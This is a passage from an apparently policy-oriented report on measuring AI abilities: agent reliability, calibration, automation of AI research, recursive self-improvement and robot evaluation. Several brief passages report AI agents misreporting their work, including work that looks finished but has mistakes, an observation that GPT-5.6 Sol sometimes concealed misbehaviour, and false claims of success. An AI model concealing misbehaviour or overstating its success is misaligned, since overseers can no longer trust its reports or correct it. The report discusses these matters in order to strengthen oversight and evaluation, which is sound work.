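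There is also a gap in software work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses the companies' own data on research tasks to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

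Naam concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading about current abilities. Part of the difference comes from whose time researchers count. METR's professionals are new to each task, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the field could be up to ten times faster. If that explains a factor of ten, a three- to fourfold gap remains, which messier work could plausibly explain. Both figures are valid, but a ministry that applies METR's hours to experienced staff will expect too much of AI.

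An average success rate also hides differences that matter to users. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure whether an agent gives consistent results when it repeats a task, copes with small changes in wording or tools, fails predictably, and avoids severe harm when it fails. They tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. Evaluators can easily measure consistency. Two agents might each succeed in 70% of attempts, but if one always succeeds on the same 70 tasks out of 100, an employer can give it those tasks and keep the rest for people.

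### Knowing when it is wrong

The employer could do something similar with an unpredictable agent if the agent could detect when it had probably failed. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it's right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

Even a perfectly calibrated system may not show people which jobs to check. Suppose two systems each do 80 out of 100 jobs correctly. The first states 80% confidence in every job, which is perfectly calibrated, but a person still has to check all 100. The second flags 25 jobs as doubtful, including 19 of its 20 failures. A person checks only those 25, leaving one failure among the other 75. The second system needs three-quarters less checking than the first, with the same success rate.

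Many tests give zero for both a wrong answer and an admission of doubt, so a model never loses points by guessing. Evaluators could instead award one point for a correct result, zero for handing the job back, and minus nine for a wrong result. Attempting a job with success probability *p* then earns *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 90%. Training can also damage calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence on exam questions matched its accuracy closely before the company trained it as an assistant, and much less closely afterwards.

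Confidence in a long piece of work is harder to assess than confidence in one answer, and agents' own reports are unreliable evidence. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents often needed close supervision because work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour. Evaluators should therefore check each agent's report against an independent inspection of the work, and count false claims of success separately from honest failures.

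### Which success rate matters for which policy

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and does not measure reliable performance. Whether this objection matters depends on what happens after a failure.

Suppose a job takes a person eight hours, and checking an AI's attempt takes one. If the check catches every failure and the person then does the job from scratch, the expected staff time is 1 + 8(1 − *p*) hours, where *p* is the AI's success rate. Using the AI saves time on average if *p* is above 12.5%. Even a system that fails half the time would be worth using, because it would reduce the expected staff time from eight hours to five.

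If nobody checks the work, the firm saves $400 of labour per job, but an undetected mistake costs $40,000. The firm gains only if the failure rate is below 1%, so the required success rate for the same job can rise from 12.5% to 99%.

| Decision | Success rate to watch | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | 1% to 10%, or lower for extreme harms | An attacker can retry and may need only one success |
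| Support for workers whose tasks AI could speed up | About 50% | People can catch failures if checking is quick |
| Plans for the loss of whole jobs | 95% to 99% | Below this, firms still need many people to check and repair |
| Permission to pay money, prescribe drugs or run equipment unsupervised | 99.9% or more, depending on the harm | Nobody can undo some of the mistakes |

These percentages are starting points, and a government should replace them with figures based on its own costs. Marcus's objection is correct for the last two rows, but for the first two, waiting for 99% would mean acting far too late.

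### What reliable long work would change

In the eight-hour example, raising the success rate from 50% to 99% cuts the staff time per job from five hours to about 65 minutes. Further improvement barely helps, because the hour of checking remains. Staff time next falls sharply when the firm trusts the system enough to check only one job in ten, which cuts it to an average of about six and a half minutes per job. Employment could therefore fall slowly while AI improves and then quickly once firms stop checking every job. Checking fewer jobs depends on success rates around 99%, where measurements are poorest, so a labour ministry has good reason to pay for large sets of repeated tasks in a few common occupations.

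Liability would become harder to assign. When an accountant approves each entry, a court can ask whether she took reasonable care. If an agent works for a week without review, it may be that no person made the harmful decision, and courts or lawmakers have to divide responsibility among the developer, the firm that used the agent and perhaps whoever supplied its tools. Measured failure rates would help insurers estimate their losses. If a firm runs 1,000 jobs a year, 0.1% of them fail and each failure does $50,000 of damage, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. But an insurer couldn't safely price the risk from that average alone, because copies of one model may make the same mistake for every client in the same week.

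Greater reliability can also weaken oversight. A reviewer who is used to finding an error in every fifth job may start approving work without reading it once errors appear in only one job in a thousand. Evaluators can test for this by planting known mistakes and recording how many of them reviewers catch. Regulators could also require a person's approval before any irreversible step, such as a large payment or the deletion of records, however well the agent has done until then. Most of a long task would still run without interruption, and the reviewer would have fewer and more important decisions to check.

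## Carrying out research, including research on AI

Research involves choosing a question, designing a study, running it, interpreting the results and judging what they are worth. AI systems are now very good at running studies, but much less dependable at deciding which studies to run and what the results mean. An AI agent that could work reliably for a month might still spend it on an unimportant question, and METR's clearly specified tasks hardly test for this.

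Most of the measurements concern research on AI itself, which AI companies want to automate and can easily record. Much of the evidence comes from the companies, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The main independent evidence on whole projects comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

| Stage | Who measured it, and how | Result |
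|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents by type of work | High-level planning was still a minimal share in August 2026 |
| Designing a study | Anthropic gave agents and two researchers the same open problem in AI safety | Agents closed 97% of a performance gap, people 23% |
| Running it | Anthropic asked successive models to speed up a small training program | About 3 times faster in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 |
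| Interpreting it | Anthropic replayed 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, and a Claude model compared the next steps | The best model beat the person 51% of the time in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 |
| Judging its worth | Kirgis and colleagues compared AI reviews of agents' papers with reviews by human experts | Both found serious faults, but the agents did not fix them |

The planning figure is weak evidence because planning would be a small share of the output even if agents did all of it. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the code for a minor experiment runs to thousands of lines. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct test, in which Wen and colleagues asked AI systems to predict which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. The systems beat human experts in some cases, but they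 only had to choose between ideas they were given.

Anthropic's design test was about how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The AI agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, while the two human researchers closed 23%. The agents worked much longer, 800 hours in total compared with about a week for the researchers. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

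The 52-fold speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting program left, and it doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster. It is more useful to compare the result with that of a skilled researcher, who needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times faster.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement, so the figures on interpretation are easy to misread. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If that rate also holds for the best model, it would choose better next steps than researchers overall only if more than 68% of their decisions at such moments had room for improvement, which seems unlikely. The model could still be useful as a second opinion when someone is stuck.

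### Two papers that the original authors rejected

Kirgis and colleagues tested all the stages together. They took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for analysing tables is meant to handle. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and a $3,000 budget for using the model. It also had computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

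On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1. The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, except that the researchers had to patch a fault in the harness. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The agents' judgement was much worse. Their first hypotheses resembled the original authors', but they dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests that could not have settled whether those hypotheses were right. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of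 changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, had answered the same questions in their own way, and had co-authored the evaluation. The study also lacks a human baseline. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and a person with only six days might well have failed too. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, and nearly all the same failures recurred. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so someone should repeat the study before a government relies on it.

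Blind peer review would remove some of these biases but add others. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, submitted three AI-generated papers to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. This result shows that an AI-generated paper can pass review, but it gives little evidence of how often that would happen.

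### Why checkable problems are easier

Anthropic's agents succeeded on a problem with a numerical score, which lets an agent try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that help. The agents in what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation had no such score, so they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer and notice when a whole approach was failing.

Successes in mathematics and science mostly fit this pattern. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model propose changes to programs and keeps those that score highest on an automatic test. It has improved on known solutions to mathematical and computing problems. The models that achieved gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad also solved problems that someone else had chosen, under known standards of proof.

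Checking AI's ideas takes longer in laboratory science. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits Google's AI Co-Scientist with validated results in three biomedical areas, but describes the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries as short. AI may have proposed many more good ideas than laboratories have had time to test. Progress has been fast on the computing side of science. R&D World reports Anthropic's own figures for Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of AI agents on scientific research tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, compared with 24.7% for Fable 5.

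Evaluators therefore need to know how much AI progress depends on checkable problems. Anthropic argues that great new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could automate most of the work without good research judgement. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is like this. An evaluator could find out by classifying a random sample of the changes that improved a recent model.

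### What the companies claim about their own research

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can do most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

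According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then researched how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Outsiders have good reason to want people to check a sample of those ratings.

The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how much Claude improved. If a lot of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised a quarter of the work to AL4. The effect on speed is smaller still. Even if the 26% were a share of staff time and staff no longer spent any time on the tasks Claude leads, the weak-link calculation would give a speed-up of only about 35%.

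OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so it's hard for outsiders to check the claim. OpenAI had an AI system classify the outcomes of its researchers' real requests. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and those tasks are shorter than the multi-day ones in the definition. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

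By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly interprets this as how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs for eight hours and finds nothing still adds a day to the total.

Survey estimates of how much AI increases productivity vary widely. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR surveyed 349 technical workers and found a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, but doubts that even this estimate is accurate. The results may differ partly because writing four times as much code does not necessarily create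 four times as much value.

### When AI research would accelerate itself

Research on AI is unusual because the systems it produces can do further research. A better AI system could find improvements faster, and those improvements would produce an even better system. If this cycle worked well enough, it could speed up progress on all the other limitations, from learning on the job to controlling robots.

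*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) distinguishes feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration. Feedback loops are very common. For example, engineers use computers to design better computers. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training. The paper derives a condition for this in a series of simple economic models.

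An even simpler model gives the basic idea. Suppose AI does all AI research, and the number of computers stays fixed. Each time AI's ability doubles, it does *a* times as much research per month. But the easiest discoveries come first, so each doubling requires *b* times as much research as the one before. If the last doubling took *T* months, the next will take

*T* × *b* / *a*.

Progress accelerates if *a* is greater than *b*. Economists usually write such conditions with elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If a 1% rise in ability increases research output by *α*% and the research needed for the next gain by *β*%, the condition is *α* > *β*.

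The following examples all start with a doubling that takes 12 months.

| Assumption | *a* | *b* | Months for four successive doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's research output doubles with its ability | 2 | 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| The same, but discoveries get harder much faster | 2 | 3 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |
| Research also needs experiments, and their number is fixed | 1.41 | 1.5 | 12, 12.7, 13.5, 14.3 |

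AI does all the research in every row, but progress accelerates in only one. Full automation is therefore not sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration in this model, although Cunningham and colleagues note that some people have treated it as sufficient.

The last row assumes that research output is the square root of the product of thinking and experiments, so doubling the thinking raises output by a factor of only 1.41. If experiments were a stricter bottleneck, extra thinking would soon add almost nothing. But better software might let the same computers run twice as many experiments, which would bring *a* back to 2. The outcome therefore depends on whether small experiments that use little compute are good enough. Anthropic's 97% result did not transfer cleanly to larger models, which suggests that such experiments sometimes aren't.

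If the company also bought more computers, progress might accelerate even with the values in the last row, but AI would not be the only cause. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments each in 2026 as they used more agents, but the company's computing power also grew significantly, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from AI. Human work can also be a bottleneck, and Anthropic says that code review by its staff has already become one.

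Even in the first row, acceleration can't continue forever. The doubling times would add up to 48 months, so the model implies infinite ability after four years. Something the model leaves out, such as the supply of chips or electricity, would have to end the acceleration before then. A government can learn from the model what to measure, but not when an acceleration might begin. Two of the paper's nine authors wrote in a METR research note (2026) that they study the subject to learn whether to expect an acceleration, and researchers do not yet have precise values for *a* and *b*.

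### Why governments might watch this first

AI systems' ability to do AI research contributes to almost every other ability they have. An unexpected acceleration would therefore make many forecasts wrong at once, including those used to plan school curricula, retraining schemes and safeguards. Bengio and colleagues say that progress could accelerate dramatically before 2030 if, for example, AI systems speed up AI research.

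Governments and companies could also find it harder to keep control. Chan and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities might arrive before the defences against them, partly because safety is harder to measure than other progress and so may be harder to automate. Agents that produce experiments faster leave people with more to review, and a company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people who might notice a problem or object. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist was worried enough to call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

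Some advances would speed up more than others. Faster AI research can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for ten years. A government concerned about one specific danger should also test for it directly, because AI could acquire the dangerous ability even if AI research doesn't speed up.

Even gradual gains can leave governments too little time to respond. A common objection is that governments could wait until they saw the gains, which would be gradual and visible. This is partly right, since AI companies still depend on human supervision and large data centres are hard to hide. But in the first row of the table, the second doubling takes nine months instead of 12, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. Less than two years after that first sign, doublings take about five months, while a new labour policy may need two to five years.

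Waiting for full automation would be a mistake for the same reason. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. METR thought the argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. It also thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

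Outsiders can see the gains only if companies disclose them. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers weeks of work by helping to train a smaller model. OpenAI did not mention this in the 81-page system card, the document that describes its models' abilities and safety tests. Anthropic did not publish its index until September, by which time Claude's share had reached 26%.

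### What an independent measure would record

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of AI research automation and its effects, and advise using them together because each has weaknesses. An independent evaluator could start with six records, most of them adapted from these measures.

| Record | What it would reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who did each of the five stages in a random sample of projects, including abandoned ones | Whether AI makes research decisions or only carries them out | Staff may forget small interventions |
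| Staff hours spent directing, correcting and checking AI | How much human help remains | Staff may check less because they are careless, not because AI is better |
| Computing power used for experiments, AI agents and safety work | Whether progress comes from better AI or more computers | Some safety research needs little computing power |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | How fast methods improve | Developers may train for the test |
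| Faults later found in AI's work, and its attempts to hide misbehaviour | Whether people can still oversee the research | Undetected cases don't count |
| Actions agents may take without approval | How much authority the company has given them | Agents may not use every permission |

Together, the records on computing power could help detect a self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a fixed score halves in 12 months, then in nine, then in seven. AI is probably responsible if the company's staff and computers stayed the same, but if the company tripled its computers over the same period, the added computers may explain the change. Companies will rarely hold their staff and computers constant, so evaluators would have to estimate how much each contributed.

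Evaluators should also compare company records with outside tests. An evaluator could run 20 shadow evaluations every six months, using questions from unpublished papers. A group of human researchers would get the same time and budget for comparison, and graders wouldn't know which papers AI wrote. The evaluator should publish every result, including failures. This would cost far more than an automatic benchmark, but it would measure the judgement that such benchmarks leave out.

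Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic says it will let outside evaluators work within the company with access comparable to that of its own employees. These evaluators could choose the sample of projects themselves and check Claude's ratings against their own. They should also examine how the company divides its computing power. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work, but the company chose that week, and a single week is little evidence of a trend.

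Companies will want to keep some of these records secret. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially, possibly combined into industry-wide figures. But combined figures could hide one company that is advancing much faster than the rest. If four companies double their models' ability every 12 months and a fifth does so every 6 months, the average is 10.8 months, which would probably cause little concern. At least one public authority should therefore see each company's figures separately.

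## Working in the physical world

An AI system that could run its own research programme would still need people to wire its data centres and replace broken chips. Plumbing, nursing and farm work also involve handling objects, which AI can do only by controlling a robot. Robots already handle objects well in places people have prepared for them, but much less well in unfamiliar places.

### Why handling objects is hard for AI

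Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet. No comparable record existed of what people do with their hands, so robotics companies have to create one. In teleoperation, a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the images and movements, and an hour's work yields at most an hour of data. Filming people is cheaper. According to Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, reports receiving about 35 minutes of new video every second from people who use its app or wear cameras. That is about 50,000 hours a day, but video doesn't record how hard someone squeezes an object.

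The right squeeze depends on friction, which a camera can't measure directly. To lift an object of mass *m* between two fingers, a robot has to press each finger against it with a force of at least

*F* = *mg* / (2*μ*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* is the coefficient of friction. A half-kilogram cup with a coefficient of 0.5 needs about 5 newtons. If the cup is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2, it needs about 12, which might crush a paper cup. *ROBOGATE* (2026) puts the point at which a common robot arm succeeds in only half its attempts at a coefficient of 0.49, and recommends rubber-coated grippers.

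Robots also have to react quickly. Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI for robots, trains its models to cope with delays of up to 0.24 seconds, long enough for a dropped cup to fall 28 centimetres. A chatbot can try a problem a hundred times with little risk, but a robot's failed attempt may break the cup or injure someone.

Unfamiliar surroundings are harder still. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) argues that the biggest challenge in robotics is doing even simple tasks in new settings, rather than agility. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compared twelve models on tasks that combine moving around with handling objects. The model that did best on new tasks succeeded in 25.2% of attempts, compared with 80.2% on tasks from its training. In new scenes, the best average success rate was 15.5%. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), no general-purpose model exceeded 30% on any task,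 and models with different designs failed in similar ways. A hospital that bought a second company's robot as a backup might therefore find that both failed on the same objects.

### How robot models learn

Many current robot models are vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes one that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. The company started with a model that already connected images with words, and added a smaller part that produces movements. During training, the model receives recent camera images and the robot's joint positions from a recording, along with an instruction such as "fold the shirt", and learns to predict the next 50 movement commands in that recording. On most of the company's robots, 50 commands make up one second of movement. In use, the robot carries out 15 or 25 of these commands,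 and the model then predicts a new set from fresh images.

Training a robot's model on recordings of clumsy attempts can make it clumsy. Physical Intelligence therefore labelled its recordings with their speed, their quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot works, its instructions always specify quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry test, a model trained with these labels kept improving as the company added lower-quality recordings, while a model trained without the labels could get worse.

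Companies also train robots in simulation, where falls do no damage. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a whole-body controller that was trained in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. The company varied the conditions widely so that the controller would also work on real robots.

### How researchers test robots

Simulation is the cheapest way to test robots, too. But NVIDIA, which sells simulation software, warns that a model tested in the simulator where it trained may simply have memorised the set-up. *X2Real* (2026) points out that real-world tests also include sensor noise, control delays and the physics of contact.

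Real-world tests are slow, and *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials. In *SUGAR* (2026), a humanoid robot carried a box successfully in 7 out of 10 trials, a result compatible with a true success rate from 35% to 93%. Choosing the most informative set-ups can reduce the number of trials needed, and the *Active Real-World* method typically saves 20 to 40 out of 100.

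Laboratories can also share the work. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025), evaluators at seven universities made more than 600 paired comparisons of seven models. The study found that these comparisons ranked the models more accurately than conventional tests at one site. *RoboColosseum* (2026) extends the approach to four types of robot and eight AI systems, and separates models tested as they are from models that receive extra training for the task. A government should want both kinds of results, since a factory can train a robot for one job but a household probably can't.

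### The best results so far

Robots' strongest results come from work they have practised. The factory figures below are from City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* and Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics*, and the warehouse figure is from Physical Intelligence (2026).

| Task | Result | How far it differed from training | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
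| Loading bearing parts in a Chinese factory | Over 98% success; more than 60,000 parts | Robots had practised on these parts about 15,000 times | The factory and the robots' maker |
| Packing customers' orders in a warehouse | No human help for 96.4% of a full shift | Model fine-tuned for this work | Physical Intelligence and its partner Ultra |
| Moving containers in a Siemens factory | Over 90% success; 60 moves an hour for more than eight hours | Robot developed for industrial work | Siemens and the robot's maker |
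| Folding a shirt | 80% success | Familiar task, but on a type of robot with no laundry training | Physical Intelligence |
| Tidying toys, folding towels and making beds | 237 of 420 attempts (56%) | Familiar tasks in 30 new homes with new objects | Figure |
| New tasks in *LocoManiLab* | 25.2% success; 10 attempts per task | New tasks | Researchers comparing twelve models |

The results are not strictly comparable. The warehouse figure, for instance, measures time without help rather than success. But the difference between practised and new tasks is too large for differing definitions to explain.

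Ten expert operators who steered the shirt-folding robot by remote control succeeded 80.6% of the time, about the same as the model. They had never folded shirts with that robot either, so they would probably have improved with practice. The model had more trouble with long tasks it hadn't seen. It couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked, but it could load the air fryer when a person told it each step. The company then used those spoken instructions to train a version that loaded the air fryer without a person guiding it.

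Figure's home trial was unusually strict for a company test. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026), the company fixed the scoring rules in advance, gave no credit for partial success, and counted any safety intervention as a failure. A robot that put away each toy 96% of the time would clear a room of 14 toys only about 56% of the time. The same model without Figure's video training succeeded 9% of the time, so the training evidently helped. But the robot had up to a minute per toy, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has independently reviewed the results.

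### Demonstrations and independent trials

In May 2026 Figure broadcast its robots sorting packages for eight hours. Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026) reports the company's claim that the robots matched the human pace of about three seconds per package. The broadcast is good evidence that the robots can sort those packages, because a live broadcast is harder to edit than a short video. But Figure chose the task and the set-up, so it is weak evidence about other warehouse work.

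Even tasks set by an outsider become less useful as tests once developers know them. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of challenges for humanoid robots, such as opening a door with a round knob. He thought home robots were 15 years away, but robots beat his test within months, as Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* recounts. Physical Intelligence solved a series of such challenges by fine-tuning its model. Holson underestimated the pace of progress, but a robot trained for a published list of tasks may still fail in an unfamiliar kitchen.

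PhAIL, a benchmark that Positronic Robotics launched in March 2026, avoids some of these problems. It measures speed and time between failures on physical robots (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). According to *Introducing PhAIL*, four models each moved items between boxes in hundreds of runs, and the operator didn't know which model was running. Smith reports in *PhAIL* that the best model worked at 5% of human speed and needed help every four minutes. Smith's article is partly AI-generated, so these figures need checking.

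### What driverless cars suggest about timing

Driverless cars took many years to get from demonstration to service. In 2004, no vehicle completed more than about 5% of a desert course set by DARPA, an American military research agency. Five vehicles finished the 2005 course. Google started a driverless car project in 2009, and the resulting company, Waymo, first opened a driverless service to the general public in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area.

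That took 15 years, although driving is a narrow ability and a car should touch nothing but the road. Robotiq, which makes robot grippers, argues that getting a vehicle to drive once was easier than dealing with later failures, for which companies had to build large testing systems. Proving safety was also slow because serious accidents are rare. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would need to drive them about 300 million miles without a death.

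General robots could spread faster than driverless cars, since mistakes in tasks like folding towels harm nobody and companies can first use the robots behind barriers in factories. They could also spread more slowly, because homes vary more than roads do. Driverless cars are a good reason to expect a delay between the first impressive demonstration and widespread use, but a government can't predict the length of that delay from them.

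### What reliable, cheap robots would change

Retraining office workers for manual jobs suits "Digital-Only AI", but cheap general robots would undermine it because they could compete for those jobs. Such robots could also relieve shortages of carers, though the evidence for this is limited. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a review of 41 studies of care robots, which found benefits for depression and quality of life alongside safety concerns. The studies do not establish that humanoid robots can safely wash or lift a patient.

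Armies could use such robots to carry supplies, clear mines and repair vehicles. Military strength might then depend more on factories and less on how many young people a country has. Governments might also be more willing to fight if they risked fewer soldiers. Household tests would be poor evidence of how well the robots would perform in war, since an enemy would try to jam or blind them.

AI would also depend less on human labour if robots could build the power stations, chip factories and data centres it needs. People now do this work, which limits how fast AI can expand and gives them a way to stop it. Even in their fastest scenario, Hobbs and colleagues expect robots in 2030 to largely trail people, except in roles for which companies have specifically developed them.

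### Why factories give warning

Unlike software updates, robots can't spread faster than factories build them. Chinese shipments of humanoid robots were about 18,000 in 2025, and City News Service expects 62,500 in 2026. In the bearing factory, a robot takes about 37.5 seconds per part and a skilled worker takes 15, so a robot running around the clock makes about 1.2 times as many parts a day as a worker on an eight-hour shift. Matching a million such workers would take about 830,000 robots. That is 13 years of production at the rate expected for 2026, or about four if production doubles every year.

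Governments can track the production and prices of humanoid robots. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that a Chinese plant opened in September with a target of more than 10,000 robots a year. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* cites a study that estimates the price of a humanoid system at 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech crowns (roughly $100,000 to $230,000) and projects a price of about $60,000 by the end of the decade. No company has yet publicly shown that humanoids pay for themselves on a car assembly line.

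The warning would be shorter if new software worked on existing robots. Salvador reports that five million industrial robots were operating in 2025. Many lack the cameras or grippers for general work, but the shirt-folding result shows that a skill can transfer from a light robot to a heavier industrial arm. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering its models over the internet to companies for use on their own robots. Governments should therefore track how many installed robots could use such models, as well as how many new robots factories produce.

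### A measure for work in unfamiliar places

A useful test would record success in unfamiliar places, human interventions per hour, and cost per completed task. The cost per task is

(hourly cost of the robot + hourly cost of human help) / tasks completed per hour.

The example below uses the speeds from the bearing factory and assumes the robot costs $8 an hour and a worker $25. It leaves out the time the robot is idle after a failure.

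| | Attempts per hour | Success rate | Human help per failure | Cost per part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 240 | About 100% | None | 10.4 cents |
| Robot A | 96 | 98% | 3 minutes | 11.1 cents |
| Robot B | 96 | 99% | 15 minutes | 14.7 cents |

Robot B succeeds more often but costs more because its failures take longer to fix, a possibility that *Physical AI* (2026) warns about. Failures can also create work for people who never chose to use the robot. In a simulation of hospital deliveries, *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) found that when robots were 98% reliable, staff had to intervene an average of 23.8 times with one robot and 64 times with six.

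*Habilis-β* (2026) describes a clear way to count interventions, in which a robot repeats a task for an hour and evaluators record one whenever the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator has to stop it. Evaluators should also count remote help. Buyers of 1X's $20,000 home robot, NEO, can schedule remote supervision for difficult tasks, and Ultra has a remote team that steps in when its warehouse robots fail.

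Where a system is tested matters as much as how many attempts it makes. With 200 attempts and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 7 points if the attempts are independent. But attempts in the same home tend to succeed or fail together. If their correlation is 0.3, the margin is about 10 points with four attempts in each of 50 homes, and about 18 points with 20 attempts in each of 10 homes. Evaluators should therefore test in many homes. They should also choose the homes after the developer has fixed the model, keep some tasks secret until the day of the test, and have people do the same tasks for comparison.

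*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) also scores safety and how robots interact with people, and evaluators should report both separately from cost. A robot that folds towels cheaply but sometimes knocks over a child should fail, even if its average score is high. A labour ministry could repeat the test every year and decide in advance to expand its retraining scheme once robots in unfamiliar workplaces need less than one intervention per eight-hour shift and cost less per task than a worker.

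## Limits on AI help with cyberattacks and biological weapons

A cyberattack can happen entirely on computers, but making a biological weapon requires skilled laboratory work. AI could therefore overcome its limits in helping with cyberattacks without better robots or improvements in anyone's manual skill. By September 2026, at least one AI system could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and build working attacks without a person guiding each step. It is much less clear how much AI helps a novice in a laboratory.

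AI companies manage both dangers with capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger an agreed safeguard or policy once a model reaches them.

### The parts of a capability threshold

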